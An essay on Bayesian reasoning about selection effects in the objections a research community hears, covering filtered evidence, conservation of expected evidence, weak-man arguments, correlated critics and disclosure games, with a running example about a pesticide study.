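# Selection effects in the counterarguments a research community hears

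## What a refuted objection can show

A selection effect arises when some kinds of evidence are more likely than others to reach an observer. The familiar cases concern data, as when a telephone survey reaches only the people who pick up, but selection effects can also occur with arguments. A community that holds a disputed view hears only some of the arguments against that view, and what its members should conclude from those arguments depends partly on how the arguments reached them.

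Suppose a research group publishes the claim that a common pesticide is killing bee colonies. Over the next few months, twenty objections arrive. Nine of the writers have misread a table of doses, six make the same point about the weather, which the group had dealt with in an appendix, and five complain about the funding. The group answers all twenty well. Its members at first gave the claim a 70% chance of being right, and now they give it 90%.

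It is hard to say whether they have learned anything about bees without knowing how these twenty letters reached them. The group may have sent its paper to every toxicologist who works on bees, and these were the best objections they could make. The letters may have come from readers of a newspaper story. Or a colleague may have sorted the post and passed on only what looked easy to answer. The members read the same twenty letters in each case, but how far the extra twenty points are justified depends on which case is true.

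### Bayes' rule and the filter

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far an observation should move a belief. Write H for the claim, meaning the view under dispute, and E for the observation. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that H is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1 and 75% becomes 3 to 1:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H))

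The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on the bee paper's claim, and one competent toxicologist then looks for faults in the paper. An objection is strong if it survives a careful reply and weak if it does not. Suppose also that if the claim is false, the toxicologist has a 60% chance of finding a strong objection and a 40% chance of finding only a weak one. If the claim is true, there may still be an anomaly that nobody can explain yet, so the chances are 10% for a strong objection and 90% for only a weak one.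 If the toxicologist finds only a weak objection, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, and the reader's probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to about 69%.

Twenty independent results like that would bring the odds to about eleven million to one. Those odds are too high for the bee paper, because six letters making the same point about the weather provide little more evidence than one, and the people who misread the table were not conducting an expert search for faults.

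The calculation also leaves out the filter, the process that decides which objections reach an audience. The observation in the formula should always include the fact that the objection reached us, and by what route, as well as the fact that it failed. Suppose the colleague with the drawer always has a weak letter available and never passes on a strong one. Then the group receives a weak objection whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%.

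Filtered evidence is evidence that someone presents because of the side it favours. It can still be informative if the audience accounts for the presenter's aims and how much evidence they had to choose from. In *Biased information as anti-information*, Gwern Branwen considers an advocate who always leads with the best argument available. The advocate's other arguments can then be no stronger than the first, so a first argument that seems mildly good on its own can be weaker than the listener expected, and can rationally make them less confident in the advocate's side.

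### Conservation of expected evidence

The reader who waited for the toxicologist could have ended up less confident. A strong objection would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.6, or one sixth, and would have cut the probability from 50% to about 14%. Before the result came in, there was a 65% chance of a weak objection, which would raise the probability by about 19 percentage points, and a 35% chance of a strong one, which would lower it by about 36. The expected change was therefore zero.

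They have to. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the general rule its name. The probability of H is an average of what it would be after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is:

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not-E) P(not-E)

Subtract P(H) from both sides and the expected change comes out at zero:

0 = (P(H | E) − P(H)) P(E) + (P(H | not-E) − P(H)) P(not-E)

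If one outcome would raise confidence in a claim, the other must lower it, and the less likely outcome must change it more. Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and on risks from AI, illustrates the error of counting both outcomes as support with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. In the trials, a bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, since witches were said to hide their true nature. Fear in prison was also taken as proof, as was calm. A research group makes the same mistake if it treats weak objections as a sign that its critics have no good arguments, and strong ones as a sign that the claim has rattled them.

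Stuart Armstrong (2013) also used the rule to defend the bee group's kind of inference. In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, he proposed that when a reader cannot test an argument directly, the best evidence for it is that able and motivated critics have attacked it and failed. Because successful criticism would have lowered confidence in the argument, failed criticism must raise it. He applied this to the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, attributing 30% of its strength to the argument itself and 70% to the failure of the replies.

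Armstrong is right about the direction of the effect, so long as the criticism could have succeeded. Most of the readers who commented on the post questioned the size of the effect. One observed that a computer could generate millions of incoherent critiques of creationism without making creationism any more credible. Another thought that a hundred experts with the same flawed objection would add little after the first few. Armstrong replied that the repetition would itself show they had nothing better. That may be so, but experts with similar training may also stop at the same obvious objection. His argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that effective criticisms, if they existed, would have appeared where his readers could find them. When a commenter asked whether he was assuming this, he said yes, and that he thought the assumption reasonable.

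The people who decide that an objection has failed are usually the people who hold the claim it challenges. Their judgment is weak evidence that the objection is wrong, because committed creationists also find the counterarguments to creationism unconvincing.

*Updating on Bad Arguments* (Guive Assadi, 2024) describes a simpler case with a single critic. Assadi gives a 10% chance to the view that the last common ancestor of octopus and cuttlefish was intelligent. Richard, a sensible friend, believes it was, and Assadi thinks there is a fair chance Richard will have a good argument. The argument turns out to be hopeless. Assadi's probability should now be below 10%, because a good argument would have raised it.

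How far the figure falls below 10% depends on how likely Assadi thought Richard was to offer a good argument. Suppose a good argument would have raised the figure to 15%. If the chance of hearing one was a half, a bad argument must lower the figure to 5%. If the chance was one in ten, a bad argument lowers it only to about 9.4%. Assadi accepted a commenter's point that if the 10% dates from before Assadi knew Richard disagreed, news of the disagreement should first have raised the figure, and the bad argument then brings it back down. Assadi still expected it to end below 10%, at least for someone who already knew that some clever people held the view. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the rule alone.

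### The weak man

The colleague with the drawer has not misquoted anyone. Every letter is genuine, and the group can reproduce each one in full. This differs from a straw man, in which a speaker distorts an opponent's argument to make it easier to refute. A reader can catch a straw man by checking the original argument.

Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin identified a second form of the fallacy, the weak man, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). A speaker using a weak man takes a real but poor argument from the other side and presents it as typical or the best. Aikin and John Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), stress that the speaker can describe that argument accurately. The用 error is in how the speaker represents the state of the debate. They also recognise a hollow man, where the speaker attacks an argument that nobody has made. In terms of Bayes' rule, a speaker using a straw man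 falsifies the observation, while one using a weak man reports it correctly but invites the audience to apply the wrong likelihood ratio.

Answering bad arguments can still be reasonable, since real people make many of them, as the blog post *The weak man* remarks. The post objects to treating the defeat of a weak argument as the defeat of a strong one. The bee group would have done nothing wrong had it written "here are replies to twenty letters", but "Our critics have been answered" implies that it has also answered the strong arguments. A group can make this mistake unintentionally. If its members pass round the silliest letters because they are funny, they can create a weak man and sincerely believe that it represents their critics.

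### Mill on hearing opponents

John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, had already asked who should be stating the objections. It is not enough, he thought, to hear an opponent's arguments from one's own teachers, in the teachers' wording and with the refutations attached. One has to hear them from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest". Mill's main reason was that people who have never felt the force of the other side do not properly understand their own. (Later psychologists found another reason to be wary of the teachers' version, since a weakened objection with its refutation attached can make people resist the stronger one, an effect known as inoculation.)

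Mill also held, much as Armstrong does, that we may presume an opinion true if people have had every opportunity to contest it and nobody has refuted it. He thought the beliefs we have most warrant for rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody accepts the invitation, or somebody does and fails, we are still far from certainty, but we have done what we can. The requirement that people have every opportunity to object is a condition on the filter, and Mill saw how easily a group could fail to meet it without noticing. Most people are reassured when "the world" agrees with them, but by "the world" they mean their own party, sect, church or class.

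According to Mill, the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books to answer them, while the laity took it on trust that the answers existed. He asked how anyone could know that an answer was satisfactory if the objectors had no chance to show that it was not. A research community is in much the same position when two or three members write all the rebuttals and everyone else knows only that the rebuttals exist.

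A standing invitation does not guarantee that anyone competent will accept, and it is also open to cranks. Mill says less about this weakness.

### Reversed stupidity

Yudkowsky's maxim about the cranks, "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", is the title of a December 2007 post that the discussion site LessWrong later reran. A commenter on the rerun mocked bloggers who see idiotic comments under their posts and conclude that they must be doing something right.

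Yudkowsky set out the reasoning again in a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine. Many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but this is no evidence against aliens, because the saucer cults would exist either way. The cults would be evidence against aliens only if real aliens would suppress them. He added that a friend who got 99% of yes-or-no questions wrong would be as useful as one who got 99% right, but the friend would have to find the truth first to be wrong so reliably. Ordinary fools are nowhere near that consistent. Yudkowsky suspected that people draw the mistaken conclusion for social reasons, because a belief loses prestige when low-status people hold it and others mistake their discomfort at agreeing with them for evidence.

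A reply on LessWrong, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, accepted most of this and added a qualification. Suppose a Mormon archaeologist reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites. Someone who knows that Mormons have a religious reason to believe this will give the report less weight than someone who doesn't. Bad reasons for a view can therefore cancel later testimony in its favour, but on this account they cannot make the view less probable than it was before anyone testified for it. One commenter went further, arguing that if many people badly want evidence for something and have found very little after years of searching, the evidence probably does not exist.

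That comment helps to reconcile Yudkowsky with Assadi, who seem to disagree about whether a bad argument for a view is evidence against it. The saucer cultists would have talked nonsense whether or not aliens existed, so their nonsense has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Richard, however, might well have had something good to say. A critic's bad argument is evidence against the critic's view if that critic would probably have found a better argument on that question had one existed.

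### Three possible answers

A refuted weak objection may support the claim. If the bee group's twenty letters came from toxicologists who wanted to find a fault, knew where to look and could easily send in what they found, their failure to find a sound objection is considerable evidence for the claim, though far weaker than eleven million to one.

A refuted objection may show nothing about whether the disputed claim is true. If the claim is that a pesticide kills bees, letters from newspaper readers who misread a table would have arrived whether or not it does, and so would letters that a colleague picked because they were easy to refute.

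A weak objection, even once refuted, may count against the claim. A group that could display its answers to hard objections but displays only its answers to weak ones may have no answers to the hard ones. Even if nobody selects which objections are displayed, a weak objection can count against the claim when true claims draw objections less often than false ones. Suppose a true claim has a 60% chance of drawing no objection, a 35% chance of a weak one and a 5% chance of a strong one, while for a false claim the chances are 10%, 45% and 45%. A weak objection then has a likelihood ratio of 35 to 45, about 0.78, and a reader who gave the claim a 50% probability should drop to 44%.

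Learning that somebody objects multiplies the odds by 0.44, and finding that the objection is weak multiplies them by 1.75, for a net factor of 0.77. A group that spends its time writing replies will remember the second step much better than the first, and may become more confident in the claim even though it now has slightly less reason to believe it.

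## How much the choice of objections matters, in numbers

Suppose the bee group sends its paper to ten toxicologists. They work separately, and each writes back with the best objection they can find. Any one of them has a 5% chance of finding a strong objection if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. (The figures are invented, and these critics are only half as likely to find a strong objection as the toxicologist in the earlier example.)

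A critic who finds only a weak objection has failed. The probability of failure is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.70 if it is false, so one failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36. A reader who began at 50% should move to 58%. The change is small because most critics would fail even if the claim were false.

Since the ten work independently, their ratios multiply:

(0.95 / 0.70)^10 = 0.599 / 0.028 ≈ 21

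Ten failures take the same reader from 50% to 95%. But the group may not see all ten letters. If a secretary passes on only one, and it is weak, the group's conclusion should depend on how the secretary chose it.

| What the group receives | Likelihood ratio | A reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One letter picked at random, which is weak | 1.36 | 58% |
| All ten letters, all weak | 21 | 95% |
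| The best of the ten, which is weak | 21 | 95% |
| The weakest of the ten, which is weak | 1.000006 | 50% |
| Ten weak letters repeating one critic's work | 1.36 | 58% |

How much the group learns from a weak letter depends on how the letter was chosen. If it is the best of the ten, the other nine are weak too, and the group learns as much as it would from reading them all. If it is the weakest, the group learns almost nothing, because the weakest letter can be strong only if all ten critics found strong objections, and even for a false claim the chance of that is about six in a million.

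The group gets the full 21 from the best letter only if its secretary can recognise a strong objection. A secretary who picks the most eloquent letter, or the one from the most famous university, may be choosing almost at random with respect to strength, in which case the ratio falls back to near 1.36.

### Critics who share a source

Readers seldom know whether ten critics really worked separately. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten took their objection from one colleague, and otherwise they were independent. The likelihood ratio for ten weak letters is then

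(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.599) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.028) ≈ 2.1

This is much closer to 1.36 than to 21. One critic would often miss the fault in a false claim, but ten independent critics would almost never all miss it. So if the claim is false and ten weak letters have arrived, copying is a much more likely explanation than ten independent failures to find the fault.

Copying is only one way for critics to be dependent. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources who use the same evidence, sources who confer, and sources who share a background. In its example, two friends both predict a storm. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and each friend relays a report correctly 80% of the time. One friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if the two heard different reports,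 but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

A standard way to express the loss is as an effective number of independent sources:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The ten critics count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many critics the group adds. Clemen and Winkler studied such ceilings for estimates with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and found them "remarkably low".

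ρ is hard to measure for human critics of a disputed claim because nobody yet knows which of them are wrong. Researchers can measure it for AI judges by asking a panel of models the same questions, whose answers are known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could raise that number to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent voting would predict. Some of the shared errors may be faults in the answer key, which was a majority vote of 100 people on questions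 that often divided them. But Kohli found about the same effective number on a different kind of task.

More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small models, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from three different companies were right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

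If toxicologists resemble these models, the bee group might learn more from adding a statistician or a beekeeper than an eleventh toxicologist. But it would still want the toxicologists, because the three leading models reached better majority verdicts than the larger mixed panel, even though their effective number was only 1.4.

At a correlation of 0.21, ten failed critics would count as about 3.5 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 21 to about 2.9. This conversion is rough. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number describes how much independent information a panel has lost, and that 3.5 judges could not simply replace the panel.

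Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Pilditch and colleagues review results on measuring devices of unknown reliability. Several positive readings from one device give some reason to think that it works, and this can outweigh the benefit of using a second device. They also show that the calculation soon reaches a limit. If a third friend, Danny, has talked to both of the others and we hear only from Danny, we can't use a standard Bayesian network to work out how much less to trust Danny when the two had heard the same forecast, so we have to supply that number ourselves. Much of what a research community hears about its critics is similarly secondhand.

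### When there may be a filter

So far the reader has known how the secretary chose. Now let q be the probability that a filter is at work which shows only weak objections and always has enough of them to show. With probability 1 − q there is no filter and the critics are independent. The probability of receiving n weak objections and nothing else is

q + (1 − q) × 0.95^n if the claim is true

q + (1 − q) × 0.70^n if the claim is false

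The likelihood ratio is the upper line divided by the lower. At q = 0.1 and n = 10, it is 0.639 / 0.125, so a 10% chance that the objections were filtered lowers the ratio from 21 to about 5.1.

| Weak objections, no strong ones | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 21 | 16 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 449 | 34 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
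| 50 | 4.3 million | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Without a filter, each failed objection strengthens the case for the claim. With even a small chance of a filter, the likelihood ratio rises, peaks and then falls back towards 1. If that chance is q = 0.1, the ratio peaks at 5.2 after twelve failures and is only 1.7 after fifty. Without a filter, even a true claim has only about an 8% chance of producing fifty failures in a row, whereas the filter produces them every time. A reader who began at 50% on the claim and 10% on the filter should think the filter 26% likely after ten failures and 74% likely after fifty, so the long run is stronger evidence for the filter than for the claim.

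Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in physical tests and in trials. They imagine a Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay has an error rate of 30%. But in 1% of pots the maker added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from. If every test is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises until the fifth test, then falls back towards 50%, because each further positive makes it more likely that the element was added.

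They then apply the model to police line-ups, with error rates from experiments on eyewitnesses. If 1% of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, then a probability of guilt that starts at 50% never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. If the failure rate is one in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. These results assume that a faulty line-up is run badly for every witness. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others.

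The ratio falls back to 1 only if the filter is as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If 80% of the adulterated pots were British, the probability of British origin would settle at 80%. A filter on objections may well be more likely when the claim is false, since a group with a false claim has more to hide. Suppose the filter is 5% likely if the claim is true and 15% likely if it is false. Ten weak objections then still favour the claim by 3.6 to 1, but from the forty-fourth onwards the run counts against it, and the ratio eventually settles at one third.

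It also matters whether the filter lets any strong objections through. Suppose it passes one in ten and replaces each of the others with a weak one. At q = 0.1, fifty weak objections have a ratio of 6.7, compared with 1.7 under the perfect filter, and a hundred have a ratio of about 14. So it helps a good deal if strong objections have some real chance of getting past the post room, and the group does not have to show that the post room is impartial.

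A strong objection in the pile would prove that no perfect filter was at work. Suppose nine of the ten letters are weak and one is strong. Whatever the value of q, the likelihood ratio is (0.05 / 0.30) × (0.95 / 0.70)^9, or about 2.6. If q is above about 0.25, that is better evidence for the claim than ten weak letters would be. At q = 0.5, a reader should be more impressed by a group with one objection it cannot answer than by a group that has answered everything. (A group that knew this might plant an objection that merely looked strong, which the calculation ignores.)

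Under the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant whom it unanimously found guilty. Gunn and colleagues show that, with plausible error rates, the probability of guilt does fall as the vote approaches unanimity, so the rule had a sound statistical basis. The reason in the Talmud is slightly different and concerns arguments that nobody had made. The court had to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope that somebody would find a new point for the defence, and there was little hope of that when the judges were unanimous.

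Extra weak objections can also help a claim. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) models a situation in which the amount of interest in a question is unknown and determines how many weak and strong results researchers obtain. An extra weak result in favour of a hypothesis can then make the hypothesis less probable, because it suggests that many people have been looking, which makes the lack of strong results harder to explain. Similarly, a new weak objection to the bee paper could support the group's claim if it showed that far more toxicologists had read the paper than anyone had thought. This would require that the objection came from somebody who could have made a stronger one, and that nothing prevented strong objections from reaching the group.

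### The same reports under different rules

Zack Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives a simple case in which selective reporting reverses the conclusion. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone who never lies flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

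If the reporter had decided to report those three flips however they landed, each head would double the odds that the coin is biased toward heads, so the listener should put those odds at 8 to 1, or 89%. If the reporter instead mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. The three heads multiply the odds by 8 and the seven tails divide them by 128, which leaves odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%.

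The odds change with the reporter's rule. If the reporter names three heads whenever there are at least three, the listener will hear three heads almost every time with a heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with a tails-biased one, so the odds are only about 1.4 to 1. If the listener thinks it equally likely that the reporter chose three flips at random beforehand or is listing every head, the odds are 1.05 to 1, and the listener has learned almost nothing about the coin from three true statements.

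Davis is mainly interested in listeners who are sure they know the rule a reporter uses to select evidence, but are wrong. If a coin that lands heads 99% of the time is flipped ten thousand times, there will be about a hundred tails. A reporter whom the listener believes to be impartial can list those tails and persuade the listener that the coin favours tails. Asking more reporters exposes one bad reporter, but it does not help if all of them are under the same social pressure to leave out the same things. Davis suggests that people say what they are leaving out. If a member of the bee group circulates letters as "the five silliest letters" rather than "some responses to our paper", readers know how to discount them. A commenter pointed out that announcing that one avoids a subject may be risky just when the subject has become contentious.

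A listener can safely take a report at face value, ignoring the rule for choosing what to report, exactly when the report was equally likely in every state of the world compatible with it. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, sets out this condition, which statisticians call coarsening at random. The Monty Hall puzzle fails it. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, the host could have opened either door 2 or door 3. The report of a goat behind door 3 was therefore more likely if the car is behind door 2, and if the host chooses at random when free to do so, the probability that the car is there is two thirds. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely, and that in some settings no reporting rule could satisfy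 it.

A reader who knows nothing about the rule has a harder problem. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects it perfectly. A patient's result is missing. The patient is certainly well if the clinic loses only negative results, and certainly ill if it loses only positive ones. With no information about why results go missing, they argue, the probability of illness could be anything from 0 to 1, so we can't assume it is still 1%, and the only solution is to find out how the clinic loses results. Most readers don't need to be this strict. The bee group knows who opens its post, even if it doesn't know exactly what that person throws away, so it can make an honest guess at q, which is better than no answer.

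### Can a reader allow for every possible filter?

The calculation with q covered only two cases, a perfect filter or none. In principle, a listener could assign some probability to every rule a speaker might use to choose what to say, then use Bayes' rule to work out which one is right. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued that no listener whose beliefs a computer could calculate can fully do this, even if the speaker never lies.

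The argument makes three assumptions about the listener. The listener gives some probability to every rule that a computer could follow efficiently. The listener also trusts the speaker completely, and so becomes certain of X on learning that the speaker has asserted it. The probabilities the listener gives to a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.

Suppose the speaker now recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, one after another. After enough of them, the listener can become more than 50% confident that the speaker's rule is to recite these theorems. The listener then thinks there is a more than 50% chance of eventually hearing any given theorem. Since the listener trusts the speaker, each theorem must already have a probability above 50%, and its negation a probability below 50%. A program that could calculate these beliefs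 could therefore separate everything the axioms prove from everything they refute. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

In the comments, one reader asked why the listener could not be mistaken about which statements are theorems. Demski answered that the listener is confident in a rule that implies each of the assertions, and that in the Bayesian account of belief a hypothesis implies all its consequences at once, leaving none for the listener to work out later. The reader still thought the problem came from asking the listener to foresee everything the speaker would ever say, and had little to do with honesty or filtering. Another commenter replied that the contradiction needs both the foresight and the trust. Demski maintained that each assumption was harmless by itself, but agreed that the result might be better framed as one about the limits of a certain kind of learner.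 Demski said the framing in terms of filtered evidence came from the puzzle that had led to the result.

I think the critic of the framing has the stronger argument, because a silent machine printing theorems would cause much the same difficulty if the listener trusted its output.

The result means that a reader has to leave out some possible filters. A reader who leaves out the real one is in the same position as Davis's listener, who was sure of the wrong rule. The result does not affect the calculation with q, which considers only two arrangements.

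### Choosing critics in order to be reassured

Suppose the bee group wants reassurance whether or not its claim is true. It might try to choose reading that will probably favour the claim. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this could work, and suggested that someone who wanted to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Bernhard Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* argues that it cannot work for anyone who knows they are doing it.

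Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the inquirer should expect it, on average, to increase the support for the claim. Choosing a creationist book over a biology textbook need not bias an inquiry against evolution, because a reader who knows what kind of book it is already expects it to contain awkward facts about evolution. If the facts are less awkward than expected, the book supports evolution. Jurors likewise know before the prosecution's speech that it will make the defendant look guilty, so it should move them only if it is better or worse than they expected.

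If the group asks a friend to read all ten critics' letters and report only if every one is weak, there is a 31% chance of a report, which would raise the group's confidence from 50% to 95%. Silence would lower it to 29%. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 50%, as conservation of expected evidence requires, so the group can't expect this arrangement to raise its confidence.

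Continuing an inquiry until the results look good does not help either. Salow considers an inquirer who tosses a coin, which is either fair or biased towards heads, until heads are ahead. Heads will certainly get ahead at some point, but their lead need not be evidence of bias. If a biased coin lands heads two thirds of the time, a head on the first toss favours bias by 4 to 3, but 50 heads and 49 tails favour a fair coin by about 240 to 1.

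The argument requires rejecting a view that many philosophers hold. On this view, someone who sees a red wall has conclusive evidence that it is red, while someone who sees a white wall under red light learns only that it looks red, and cannot tell that they have learned less. If so, Salow could ask a friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular and to shine a red light on it if he is not. Looking at the wall might then prove that he is popular, but could never give him evidence that he is not. He thinks this is absurd, and concludes that we must always be able to tell from our evidence what that evidence is. He admits that this is radical, and that some readers will prefer to accept that biased inquiry is possible.

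Salow's proof also assumes that inquirers forget nothing and know exactly what each piece of evidence supports. The second assumption is doubtful for arguments. An essay in Phenomenal World gives the example of a friend who flips a coin, looks at it, and says with a slight grin that you might want to think about heads. The grin may be a hint, a trick or a double bluff, and even a rational person may not know how to react. A difficult objection can be ambiguous in the same way, so the proof does not settle whether a group could bias its inquiry by choosing which objections to study closely.

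Even where the proof holds, it concerns what the evidence supports, which may differ from what people believe. Salow accepts that selective reading may well produce the beliefs people want, because they tend to give too little weight to how their evidence was selected. The bee group can therefore reassure itself with ten easy letters if it ignores how those letters were selected.

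## When critics and defenders choose which arguments to show

The secretary and the coin reporter each followed a rule that the listener had to work out. Critics and defenders are easier to interpret in one respect, because the audience usually knows what they want. Someone who wants to win an argument has a reason to show their best material, so the audience can learn something from what they leave out.

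### The clever arguer

*The Bottom Line*, a post Yudkowsky published in 2007, describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Certain signs hint at which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B.

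Yudkowsky argues that the conclusion at the bottom depends on who won the bidding, not on where the diamond is. A curious inquirer who studied all the signs first would have written a conclusion that did depend on the diamond's location.

A blogger called dkl9 thought this too severe. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023) argues that someone with ordinary resources will struggle to make a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is somewhat more likely to appear if the claim is true. That seems right, and Yudkowsky need not disagree, since he was writing about the arguer's conclusion and dkl9 about the case made for it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a follow-up published the same year as his original essay, Yudkowsky accepts that each true statement the arguer makes is evidence, so long as the listener also allows for the arguer's choice to make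 it. If both boxes carry hundreds of ambiguous signs, a good arguer can make a case for either, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

Replying to a comment on the follow-up, Yudkowsky said that the listener's confidence should rise with each point, then drop when the arguer stops, because stopping rules out any further points. Suppose a box with a diamond has one, two or three favourable signs with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and an empty box has them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The arguer names every favourable sign on box B, one at a time. The first sign leaves the listener at 50%, since every box has at least one. The second raises the figure to 62.5%, and a third would raise it to 75%. If the arguer stops after two, it falls back to 50%, because both kinds of box are equally likely to have exactly two signs. If lightning had killed the arguer after the second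 sign, the listener should have stayed at 62.5%, because an interruption doesn't rule out a third sign.

All this assumes the listener knows whose side the arguer is on. One commenter pointed out the owner of box B could pay somebody to argue badly for box A.

Yudkowsky also warned against using an opponent's selectivity as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who has followed a dispute for years probably already knows the best arguments for their own side. An opponent's omission of those arguments gives that person no new reason to favour their side, and the awkward facts the opponent did mention still count.

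### When silence is bad news

Economists model speakers like the arguer with disclosure games, in which an interested party cannot lie but can choose what to reveal. Suppose everyone knows that the bee group has run a second field trial. The trial's score, from 1 to 5, measures how well it supports the claim, and each score was equally likely. The group can publish the score or keep quiet, and it wants readers to think the score is as high as possible.

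If readers took silence to mean an average score, they would guess 3, and a group with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish. Readers would then conclude that a silent group has a 1, a 2 or a 3, which averages 2, so a group with a 3 would gain by publishing too. That would leave only 1 and 2 among the silent, with an average of 1.5, so a group with a 2 would also publish. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, silence comes to mean a 1, and readers learn a group's score whether or not it publishes.

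Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of the result in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* proves it for a salesman who can be as vague as he likes about a product but cannot say anything false. The salesman could always reveal everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so by conservation of expected evidence, the average estimate across all possible products is the same whether or not he reveals everything. Since the averages are equal and his reports never produce a lower estimate than full disclosure would, they can never produce a higher one either.

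The result depends on the buyer being able to detect concealment. In effect, Milgrom says, the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested, but did not pursue, a model in which the buyer is unsure how many facts the salesman has. Ronald Dye took up that kind of case in 1985.

Suppose the bee group may not have run a second trial at all, and has no way to prove that it hasn't. Let p be the probability that there was no trial. If there was one, its score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The group publishes any score above some threshold t. A silent group either has no trial, in which case the readers' best guess at what one would show is 1/2, or has a score below t, which on average is t/2. A group with a score of exactly t must do equally well either way, so t has to equal the readers' estimate after silence:

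t = (p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × t × t/2) / (p + (1 − p) × t)

The solution is t = √p / (1 + √p). If there is a 25% chance that no trial took place, the group can hide any score in the bottom third, and readers who hear nothing will estimate one third. If the chance is only 1%, it can still hide the bottom 9%. Readers still lower their estimate when they hear nothing, though much less than before. This hurts a group that has no trial, since in the 25% case readers lower their estimate from a half to a third.

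A speaker who is unsure of the audience's preferences may also keep quiet. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) takes its title from this case. The bee group, for example, may not know whether a regulator would welcome or resent a high estimate of harm.

### A critic with room for one objection

Critics rarely have room for every argument. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the available facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the least favourable one reported. Milgrom assumed that the facts are independent given the product's quality, and that better products tend to yield better facts.

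Gwern Branwen's point about advocates who lead with their best argument rests on the same reasoning. Statisticians would call the omitted arguments censored data, because the listener knows only an upper limit on their strength.

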